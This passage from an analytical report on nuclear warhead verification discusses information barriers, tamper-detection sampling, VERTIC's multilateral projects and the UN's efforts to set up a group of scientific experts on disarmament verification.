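Cliff and colleagues compare this favourably with the UK-Norway device, which in 2009 checked only for the presence of a material. They argue, rightly, that checking three attributes gives greater confidence that an object is a warhead. But the Trilateral partners had decided early on not to try to establish that the objects were warheads or warhead parts, because they thought the risk of revealing secrets was too high. They chose instead to monitor plutonium, which was easier.

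They demonstrated a prototype but never put the system into use. The United States wanted to submit whole pits, while Russia wanted to melt its pits into two-kilogram balls first, and new governments in both countries lost interest. The main technical report was still confidential in 2010, so outsiders could learn little from the six years of work.

### From cobalt to plutonium

By 2015 the British and Norwegian scientists had adapted their barrier to plutonium. It checked that plutonium was present and that the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 was above an agreed threshold. The barrier hid the exact ratio, because a host may regard it as secret. The parties would have to fix the threshold in advance, since an inspector who could keep changing it would soon work out the true ratio from the passes and fails. In 2010 the partners had also planned to check for a minimum mass, but the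 2015 device did not measure mass.

The first realistic tests took place in autumn 2012 at Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland, with inspectors from Euratom, the European nuclear safeguards body, present. The scientists measured plutonium samples of several hundred grams with a range of isotopic ratios, then modified the device to make it more accurate. In 2014 they tried the improved analysis on internationally recognised reference samples. They used the results to estimate how often the barrier would wrongly pass or fail a sample in the laboratory, but the UK-Norway Initiative's 2015 paper gives no error rates. This is a serious omission, because readers can't judge how far to trust a green light without knowing how often it comes on by mistake. The partners called the barrier a research tool and said that several factors would make it hard to use in practice.

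They also promised to publish detailed reports on the design, and the algorithm later appeared on the Initiative's website, which allowed others to look for faults. Reistad, Syed and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating the method of UK - Norway initiative Information Barrier*, applied the algorithm to gamma data from plutonium samples measured during the project. Their preliminary results showed some discrepancies in how it fitted the peaks in the data, and they thought its designers had paid too little attention to background radiation. Syed, Hustveit and colleagues (2021), in *Testing And Verifying Information Barrier Methodology On Spent Fuel Assemblies*, tried it on data from used reactor fuel. It agreed well with an established analysis program, although other radioactive materials in the fuel caused some discrepancies.

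Several of these scientists worked for institutes that had taken part in the Initiative, so they had little reason to exaggerate its faults. The sensitivity to other materials matters most, because a host could add a radioactive source to make the barrier give a false result.

### Why a pass does not identify a warhead

Even a perfect reading would not solve the initialisation problem. A green light on the 2015 device means that the container holds plutonium of the declared grade, but a storage can of plutonium metal or a pit from a different weapon could produce the same light. The Norwegian reviewers had described how a host could exploit this by removing some of the fissile material from a real warhead before the check, or by building a fake that gives off the right radiation. The partners in the UK-Norway Initiative accepted in their 2010 paper that a barrier could show only that an object's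 attributes were consistent with a nuclear weapon.

Checking more attributes would make a fake harder to build, but the host has to declare something about each one. For example, the software cannot check for a minimum mass if the host will not give any indication of the mass.

Field Test 34, the American exercise of 1967, measured this trade-off. Inspectors tried to tell 40 real weapons from 32 fakes. When they could only examine, measure and weigh the outside, 48 per cent of their judgements were correct, which is worse than the 56 per cent they would have scored by calling everything real. With radiation instruments and X-ray images, they reached 80 per cent. Over the whole test, the highest level of access exposed 112 items of classified information, compared with 34 at the lowest. The hosts made no effort to hide these secrets, so a careful host would reveal fewer. Even so, no nuclear-weapon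 state is likely to offer the level of access at which inspectors scored 80 per cent.

Documents do little to confirm what a container holds. In the 2009 exercise, Torland supplied a partial history of its bomb, with a serial number, dates and signatures, and let a few inspectors see the outer casing. The inspectors could compare the casing with the documents, but Torland had produced both. According to an AWE study, even a genuine warhead may come from outside the stockpile that the treaty is meant to reduce. A host could present such a warhead and keep the one it had promised to destroy.

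Another approach is to compare each warhead with a reference warhead, known as a template or "golden copy". The host then does not have to declare any values, and the comparison can cover many more features. But if the reference is a fake, every matching fake will pass and real warheads will fail, so the inspectors must first establish that the reference is genuine. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, suggest taking the reference from a randomly chosen deployed weapon. This is sensible because a state that relies on its missiles for deterrence has good reason not to arm them with dummies. But the inspectors would need access to an operational base, and would have to protect the reference or its measurements from tampering for as long as they used them.

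### Trusting the equipment

Equipment authentication is meant to assure the inspector that the device gives true readings, while certification is meant to assure the host that it is safe and leaks no secrets. These needs conflict because once either side has examined the device in private, the other can no longer be sure that nobody has altered it. The UK-Norway partners found that satisfying both sides, and then guarding the approved equipment, was elaborate and slow.

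They wrote two versions of the software that did the same calculation, to see which would be easier to check. One was in Ada, which people can read fairly easily but which needs a complex program, a compiler, to turn it into machine code. The other was in assembly code, which is harder to follow but much closer to the machine's own instructions.

Cliff and colleagues pointed out that the project had left the link between the sensor and the barrier unprotected. The sensor receives the complete secret signal, which someone could copy or change before it reached the software. A host could feed in pulses that imitate plutonium and get a green light from a barrier that was working correctly. An inspector who tapped the cable could collect the secret data. The criticism is strong because neither joint design nor published software protects against either attack.

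In Field Test 34, the inspectors caught seven of 187 falsified measurements of uranium and plutonium, a detection rate of 4 per cent. In some cases the hosts had adjusted an instrument by remote control. The test's final report still considered the 4 per cent rate a substantial risk for a host that cheats. The chance of being caught at least once rises to about 56 per cent over 20 independent attempts, but the host may need only one.

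Even 4 per cent may overstate the chance of detecting falsification by a skilled host. Most of the seven detections were due to equipment faults or mistakes by laboratory staff. A team of three specialist scientists faced 12 falsified measurements and caught none. Repeated use of the same rigged instrument would also not give inspectors independent chances to detect it, since a trick that works once will probably work again.

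Cliff and colleagues favour a Trilateral Initiative method for dealing with tampering. The host builds several copies of the device, and the inspectors seal some and take the others away to examine. The Trilateral partners also considered having the IAEA build the equipment, but the states might then have needed up to 18 months to review it.

As a hypothetical example of such sampling, suppose the host supplies ten identical devices. The inspectors pick one at random for use and take apart four of the others, and they always recognise a rigged device when they open it. The host succeeds in cheating if the device in use is rigged and none of the four opened devices is.

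| Devices rigged | Chance that the device in use is rigged | Chance that the four opened are then all clean | Chance that the host succeeds | Chance that the inspectors find a rigged device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/10 | 1 | 10% | 40% |
| 2 | 2/10 | 5/9 | 11.1% | 66.7% |
| 3 | 3/10 | 5/18 | 8.3% | 83.3% |

The host does best by rigging two devices, but is then six times as likely to be caught as to succeed. That is a much better deterrent than the 4 per cent of 1967. Opening more devices would not reduce the 10 per cent in the first row, because a single rigged device escapes detection whenever it is the one in use. To lower that figure, the inspectors would need a larger batch or a thorough check of the device after use, but the UK-Norway design ruled out checking the module that processed the data afterwards.

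### Work in 2025 and 2026

The example assumes that inspectors can recognise a rigged device after taking it apart. They often cannot do this with modern chips, because each chip contains millions of components too small for X-ray imaging to resolve. Kowitt and colleagues, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, avoid the problem by building a barrier without such chips or any software. Their analogue circuit has about 500 simple parts, such as resistors and transistors, large enough to examine one by one. Only 15 handle the raw signal, so the host also has less to check.

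The circuit counts neutrons instead of gamma rays. Each isotope absorbs neutrons strongly at certain energies. The experimenters fire a short burst of neutrons through the object at a detector. Slower neutrons have less energy and arrive later, so the arrival time indicates the energy. The circuit counts only the neutrons that arrive within an agreed time window and blocks the rest. One window, from 54 to 58 microseconds after the burst, covers an energy that uranium-235 absorbs strongly. Another, from 95 to 105 microseconds, contains no strong absorption by either of the uranium isotopes in the test. The more uranium-235 in the beam, the lower the ratio of the first count to the second.

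In the test, highly enriched uranium gave a ratio of 0.372 and depleted uranium, standing in for a fake, gave 0.482. The difference was about six times the combined measurement error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The inspector sees the two counts instead of a pass or fail. To stop anyone working back from the counts to the object, the experimenters placed a second piece of uranium in the beam, and the host would keep the thickness of that piece secret.

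This is progress on checking the electronics, but the test was easy. The samples were thin plates from opposite ends of the enrichment range. The same uranium served as both the reference and the honest candidate, so their match shows that the readings are repeatable. The circuit has yet to match a second genuine item to the reference. The experimenters have not tried it on plutonium or on a fake with the right material in the wrong shape. The neutron source's output varied by more than 15 per cent on one day, and the main result uses only the two days when it was steady. Kowitt and colleagues also leave authenticating the detector, its cables and the neutron source to future work, so the weakness VERTIC identified in 2010 remains.

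They propose a stricter form of sampling. The inspectors supply *n* copies, the host destroys all but two, and the parties use the remaining two interchangeably. They put the chance of an undetected malicious substitution at 2/[*n*(*n* − 1)], or 2.2 per cent for ten copies, which is the chance that two rigged copies are the two survivors. With ten copies, a single rigged copy would survive 20 per cent of the time. Comparing the two survivors would expose it only if their readings differed, so a copy that counted correctly while secretly storing data would go undetected.

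Other researchers have worked on how to establish where a warhead comes from. Perry and Zhukov (2025) propose a "warhead passport" in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*. Whenever a state moves, services or dismantles a warhead, it sends its treaty partner a cryptographic commitment, a string of characters that fixes the new record without revealing it. Each commitment is linked to the previous one, so the state cannot later rewrite the warhead's history. The state also sends a mathematical proof that the change obeyed the treaty's rules, and the partner can ask to see selected records.

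Such a history would be much stronger evidence than the papers Torland handed over in 2009, because a host would have to start falsifying it years before the dismantlement. Its accuracy would still depend on what the state originally entered. Perry and Zhukov expect those entries to be accurate because a state that loses track of its own warheads endangers itself. That is a reasonable argument about routine record-keeping, but a state could deliberately leave a warhead out of the record. Inspectors would also need a tag or a measurement to connect the record with the object in the container.

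## From two states to many: VERTIC's later projects and international verification

Britain and Norway had to satisfy only each other, but under a treaty on warheads, many governments whose inspectors had never entered the plant would also have to accept the result. From 2011, VERTIC ran its own projects on how to involve more of these governments in verification.

### The multilateral verification project

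The Norwegian foreign ministry funded the first of these projects, which ran from August 2011 to 2015. According to VERTIC's *Supporting multilateral verification of nuclear disarmament*, the project aimed to work out how groups of states and international organisations could verify disarmament, and to learn what governments, including those without nuclear weapons, thought of the idea. VERTIC held six expert meetings, in Johannesburg and Farnham in 2012, Stockholm in 2013, Cape Town and Aschau in Germany in 2014, and London in March 2015.

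Between meetings, VERTIC's staff built an imaginary setting for disarmament, with a modelled nuclear fuel cycle, disarmament scenarios and dismantlement plants. Because the plants are invented, their layouts contain no secrets, and experts from any country can discuss them in detail.

VERTIC also held three public seminars in Vienna with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), a research institute. The first, in December 2013, covered verification in general. The other two, in 2014, dealt with the lessons of the Trilateral Initiative and with the IAEA's inspections in Iraq between 1991 and 1998. Three research reports followed in late 2015. VERTIC's summary of the project does not name the participants or their governments, so it is hard to judge how far the meetings reached beyond people who already favoured the idea.

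### The argument for including more states

In April 2013 Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, who had written VERTIC's 2010 report on the Initiative, joined their colleague David Keir in arguing for multilateral verification in a briefing paper, *Nuclear disarmament verification*. Chalmers (2015), in *The IAEA and Nuclear Disarmament Verification*, a primer from the same project, also gives VERTIC's reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

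1. How much checking the parties to an agreement want depends on how well they know and trust each other. Two friendly nuclear-weapon states might be content with very little.
2. Other states would then have few ways of telling whether the two were keeping their agreement.
3. Those other states have a stake in the result, because the NPT obliges all its parties to pursue negotiations on disarmament.
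4. They should therefore have a part in the verification.

Chalmers adds that a wider group would bring new ideas and that its members would watch one another, so a host could worry less about any of them abusing its access. He accepts that such a system would be technically and politically harder to run, but thinks it could produce deeper and wider confidence.

The first three steps are sound, but the fourth does not quite follow. A state can have a stake in the result without sending inspectors. Most governments rely on the IAEA's professional staff to check their neighbours' nuclear material. It also does not follow that disarmament has to wait for multilateral verification, since VERTIC itself notes that most disarmament so far has been bilateral or informal.

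Some evidence supports the claim about new ideas, since the Norwegian reviewers of 2006 found weaknesses in Britain's early studies. The claim about deeper confidence is doubtful, because the NPT forbids Britain to show Norwegian scientists some things that it can lawfully show American ones. A mixed team would therefore have to work with less information than a team from two nuclear-weapon states. Inspectors who watch each other may also deter spying, but each extra country is another place where secrets could leak. The argument for multilateral verification is therefore that it could convince more states, although the inspectors would probably see less.

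### What the IAEA could do

Chalmers favours working through the IAEA. Every nuclear-armed state except North Korea is a member, and in 2015 the agency was applying safeguards in 181 non-nuclear-weapon states. Its statute lets it apply safeguards to any bilateral or multilateral arrangement if the parties ask.

How well prepared the agency is depends on the task. Putting a plant that once made weapons material under civilian safeguards is close to its normal work, and Chalmers thinks it might take little more than a year. Dismantling a large arsenal would take many years and need new tools and procedures. Verifying that weapons research had ended would be even harder, because design files are easy to copy and scientists keep their knowledge.

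The IAEA cannot take on any of these tasks on its own initiative. It needs a request from the parties, a resolution of the UN Security Council or a ruling by the International Court of Justice. Its 35-member Board of Governors must then approve the agreement, and its member states must fund the work. In 2013 the agency's director general called it "lacking" in disarmament. VERTIC surveyed member states in 2014 and 2015 and found strong support for a broad IAEA role but no agreement on how the agency should prepare for one.

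Chalmers points to South Africa, Iraq and Libya as evidence that the agency can do such work. These cases show that its inspectors can reconstruct a weapons programme from records, buildings and material. But South Africa had dismantled its bombs before the inspectors arrived, and Iraq and Libya never finished building one. The agency has yet to follow an intact warhead through a dismantlement plant.

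### A standing group of experts

The test-ban treaty offered VERTIC another model. In 1976 governments set up a group of scientific experts in Geneva to work out how countries could pool seismic data. The group met until 1996 and held its first large trial of its methods in 1984. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) traces the treaty's verification system to this work.

In 2017 VERTIC proposed a similar group for disarmament verification, to start in the early 2020s. It planned consultations in Africa, Asia, Europe and Latin America. VERTIC's *Verification Matters No 13* (2017) reports on four workshops and argues that a permanent group could turn a small, scattered network of specialists into a lasting programme open to more countries.

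The comparison is strongest on timing. Negotiations on the test ban began only in 1994, after the seismologists had worked for nearly two decades. When the politics changed, governments could draw on tested methods and experts who already knew each other. The lack of a warhead treaty in 2017 was therefore no reason to delay work on verification.

Warhead verification differs from seismic monitoring in who can obtain the data. Any country can record an earthquake, share the recording and compare its analysis with those of others, which exposes mistakes. Only the nuclear-armed states have measurements of warheads, and the NPT limits what they may share. An international group would have to work with mock-ups and substitute materials, and most of its members could never check for themselves whether a method works on real warheads. Inspectors at a dismantlement also depend on the host for access,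 whereas a seismic station can detect a nuclear test without the testing country's help.

Such a group could still do useful work on anything whose design can be public, such as seals, cameras, sampling plans and information barrier software. It would have much more trouble with the initialisation problem, because most of the missing evidence is secret.

### The proposal at the United Nations

VERTIC aimed its proposal at a new UN body, a group of governmental experts on disarmament verification that the General Assembly had approved by 175 votes to none in December 2016. The group's 25 experts were to meet in Geneva for three five-day sessions in 2018 and 2019, and VERTIC designed its consultations to inform them (VERTIC 2017). VERTIC's *Defining a group of scientific experts for disarmament verification* (2017) announced that the project would end with a recommendation to the UN experts.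 In October 2017 VERTIC presented its findings at UN headquarters in New York, in a seminar it hosted with the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) (VERTIC, *Seminar strengthening nuclear disarmament verification*, 2017).

A further group of up to 25 governmental experts followed, with four week-long sessions planned for 2021 and 2022. According to UNODA, the subjects the Assembly asked the group to consider included the idea of a Group of Scientific and Technical Experts. The United Nations' *Final report of the Group of Governmental Experts* discusses the idea at length, but the members could not agree to create the new body. The Russian Federation later pointed out that they had also disagreed on whether to develop verification methods before there is a treaty to verify, and took this as proof that the basic concepts were not ready. The seismic precedent is a fair answer to the objection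 about timing, but it does not address worries about secrecy.

Brazil and Norway continued to promote the idea. They described their plan as flexible and open to as many countries as possible, and VCDNP's *A Group of Scientific and Technical Experts on Nuclear Disarmament Verification* confirms that the seismic group inspired it. On 24 December 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted the resolution they sponsored, *Group of Scientific and Technical Experts on Nuclear Disarmament Verification* (2024), by 164 votes to one, with one abstention. The resolution only asked governments for their views on establishing the group. The EU replied that all its members had voted for the resolution in committee. At the Assembly's 2025 session, the two countries introduced a draft to establish the group, and Egypt acknowledged their good intentions, according to a United Nations transcript.

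VERTIC has stayed involved from outside, and in October 2025 it advertised a webinar on the group with the NPSGlobal Foundation. In April 2026 it helped organise a workshop in Cape Town for experts from non-nuclear-weapon states, where Persbo spoke of the UN group as forthcoming. He now directs the Open Nuclear Network (ONN), another research organisation. ONN's *Andreas Persbo Speaks at Cape Town Workshop on Nuclear Disarmament Verification* (2026) summarises his view that many of the technical solutions for warhead verification already exist, and that the main difficulty is combining them into a system governments will accept. That seems optimistic, because inspectors still have no accepted way to confirm that a sealed container holds a genuine warhead.

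VERTIC may have influenced the UN proposal, though how much is uncertain. The proposed group had the same name at the October 2017 seminar as in the 2024 resolution, and Norway had paid for VERTIC's earlier multilateral project. But anyone could have drawn on the seismic precedent, and the record shows only that VERTIC argued for such a group early and took its case to the UN.

### Regional hubs

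An international group needs experts from countries that have never had a weapons programme. From 2018 to 2021 VERTIC ran *Regional Hubs for Research and Capacity-Building on Nuclear Disarmament Verification*, a project in several countries to build up such expertise, again funded by the Norwegian foreign ministry.

The lasting results of VERTIC's project are hard to measure. An African Nuclear Disarmament Verification Research and Innovation Hub organised the 2026 workshop with VERTIC and the University of the Western Cape, so at least one regional centre now works with VERTIC, but this does not prove that the project created it.

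### Partnerships between governments

The United States launched the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification in March 2015, with both nuclear-weapon and non-nuclear-weapon states as members. Plant (2019) writes in *The Disarmament Laboratory* that the partners first studied the dismantlement of a single warhead, which they divided into 14 steps, and then moved on to whole stockpiles and their reduction. The 14 steps came largely from a British concept, and the partners used the UK-Norway information barrier as a starting point for technical discussions. The partnership thus took some of its methods from the Initiative, but its link to VERTIC is more distant. Plant mentions no VERTIC role in it, and Chalmers lists VERTIC's multilateral project as a separate effort.

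Britain, Norway, Sweden and the United States formed a smaller group, the Quad Nuclear Verification Partnership, after first meeting in Britain in 2015. In October 2017 they held a two-week exercise called LETTERPRESS at RAF Honington, a former nuclear weapons base in eastern England. Participants used cases and containers from the WE177, a retired British bomb, and followed realistic handling procedures. They practised monitoring warheads as they were removed from deployment, rather than when they were dismantled years later. Plant considers monitoring at this earlier stage more relevant to arms control in the near future.

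VERTIC recommended in 2010 that custody should begin where a warhead is deployed, and LETTERPRESS took up that stage. This does not show that the planners got the idea from VERTIC. The Quad's connection to VERTIC is that it grew out of the UK-Norway Initiative, whose two governments also belonged to the Quad.

One Swedish participant told Plant that they had learned more in those two weeks than in any other two. By 2019 the partners had published no detailed report on the exercise, so outsiders could learn much less from it. The partners also seem to have become less ambitious. In 2016 they promised a model verification protocol, meaning a draft set of treaty rules, but by 2018 they were offering only "model verification strategies". Plant suspects that Britain and the United States were more comfortable with the weaker wording.

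VERTIC has a firmer connection with the UN's governmental experts, since it designed its 2017 consultations for them and held a seminar with the UN's disarmament office. This input is documented, but it does not make VERTIC a member of the group or show that the experts adopted its advice.

The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) has its own programme. UNIDIR's *Nuclear disarmament verification* describes a test on 8 March 2023 of procedures for confirming that a storage site at Menzingen in Switzerland held no nuclear weapons. UNIDIR's partners were the Swiss armed forces, Spiez Laboratory, Princeton University and the Open Nuclear Network. The link to VERTIC is Persbo, who now runs the network. Checking that warheads are absent is easier than checking that one is genuine, because there is no warhead data to keep from the inspectors.

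In a 2025 report for UNIDIR, Tamara Patton and Pavel Podvig proposed that a state could prove its compliance without a treaty by publishing a detailed protocol, releasing open data and perhaps inviting independent observers. This approach suits a period when governments are signing few agreements. Its weakness is that the state decides what to show, so other countries could not insist on seeing anything else.

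A UNIDIR expert panel is due to present six policy memos in Geneva on 10 December 2026, according to UNIDIR's *Exploring verification pathways* (2026). The panel works on the same subject as VERTIC, but that alone is not evidence of a link between them.

### Disarmament or diplomacy?

Tom Plant wrote his study while in charge of nuclear policy at the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank. He knew AWE's verification programme well because he had earlier presented its research to outside audiences. His assessment of Britain's work was mixed, and parts of it apply directly to the Initiative that VERTIC helped to start.

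Plant argues that the Initiative's first three years produced more mutual understanding than technical progress. He considers the collaboration valuable mainly because a nuclear-weapon state and a non-nuclear-weapon state were working together at all.

Meanwhile Britain was doing much more with the United States. The two countries started this work in 2000 but did not reveal it until President Obama's second term. They took joint measurements during the dismantlement of real British warheads, which Plant identifies as the retired Chevaline type. In 2011 they practised a monitored dismantlement in a working British nuclear plant, using a detailed mock-up that contained fissile material, whereas the bomb in Norway had held a cobalt source.

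Plant also writes that VERTIC's role as observer diminished after 2010, as the two governments grew used to working together. This was a loss, because VERTIC's 2010 report had criticised weaknesses that the governments played down, and their later work received less of this scrutiny.

More broadly, he charges that such research may serve diplomacy more than disarmament. Britain had little room to cut its arsenal further without changing what it expected the arsenal to do, and verification research let it show good faith under Article VI of the NPT. Britain had never let anyone verify the cuts it had already made. It was happy to discuss dismantling warheads, a distant prospect, but seemed less comfortable when LETTERPRESS came closer to a real commitment.

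The budget figures support Plant's argument, though less strongly than he suggests. He estimates that the research cost £2–3 million a year, and calls this less than 0.01 per cent of spending on nuclear weapons. But he compares one year of research with £40 billion of weapons spending over ten years. On an annual basis, the share is between 0.05 and 0.08 per cent, which is still very little for a country that wanted to be a "disarmament laboratory".

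Plant himself offers some defence of the Initiative. Comparing it with British-American work is somewhat unfair, because a 1958 agreement lets those two countries share nuclear secrets, while the NPT forbids Britain to share them with Norway. At the start, Britain and Norway both faced suspicion that they might accidentally break the treaty. Ten years later, joint work between nuclear-weapon and non-nuclear-weapon states seemed unremarkable, which Plant counts as a success of the Initiative.

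The Initiative also published its results for others to use, and later researchers could find faults in the barrier because its design was online. Secret work with the United States may have taught Britain more, but other countries could not have checked it in the same way. A diplomatic motive does not make such findings worthless, since the seismic experts also worked for governments with diplomatic aims. Plant's criticism is much stronger against the claim that the research brought British disarmament closer than against the claim that it taught non-nuclear-weapon states something about how to inspect.

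### The 2026 Review Conference

The NPT review conference held in New York in spring 2026 ended on 22 May without an agreed document. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the main obstacle was a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on keeping the sentence, and Iran refused to accept it. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the eight-page draft forward for adoption.

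The conference therefore made no new commitment on disarmament verification. There is little sign that verification caused the failure. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames a single regional issue, as in 2015 and 2022. At the Cape Town workshop a few weeks earlier, Persbo had said that verification still had fairly strong support among the parties even where other work had stalled. On 5 May, VCDNP and the Swiss government launched a study on how to negotiate verification systems at a conference side event, which carried no commitments (VCDNP, *Report Launch*, 2026).

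Because three review conferences in a row have failed, the parties last agreed on text about the subject in 2010. In Action 19 of that year's final document, they recognised the importance of cooperating to develop "efficient verification capabilities related to nuclear disarmament", but they set no deadline and gave no institution the task. In November 2026, Khotcholava found the parties still divided over disarmament (*The fault lines that persist six months on*, 2026).
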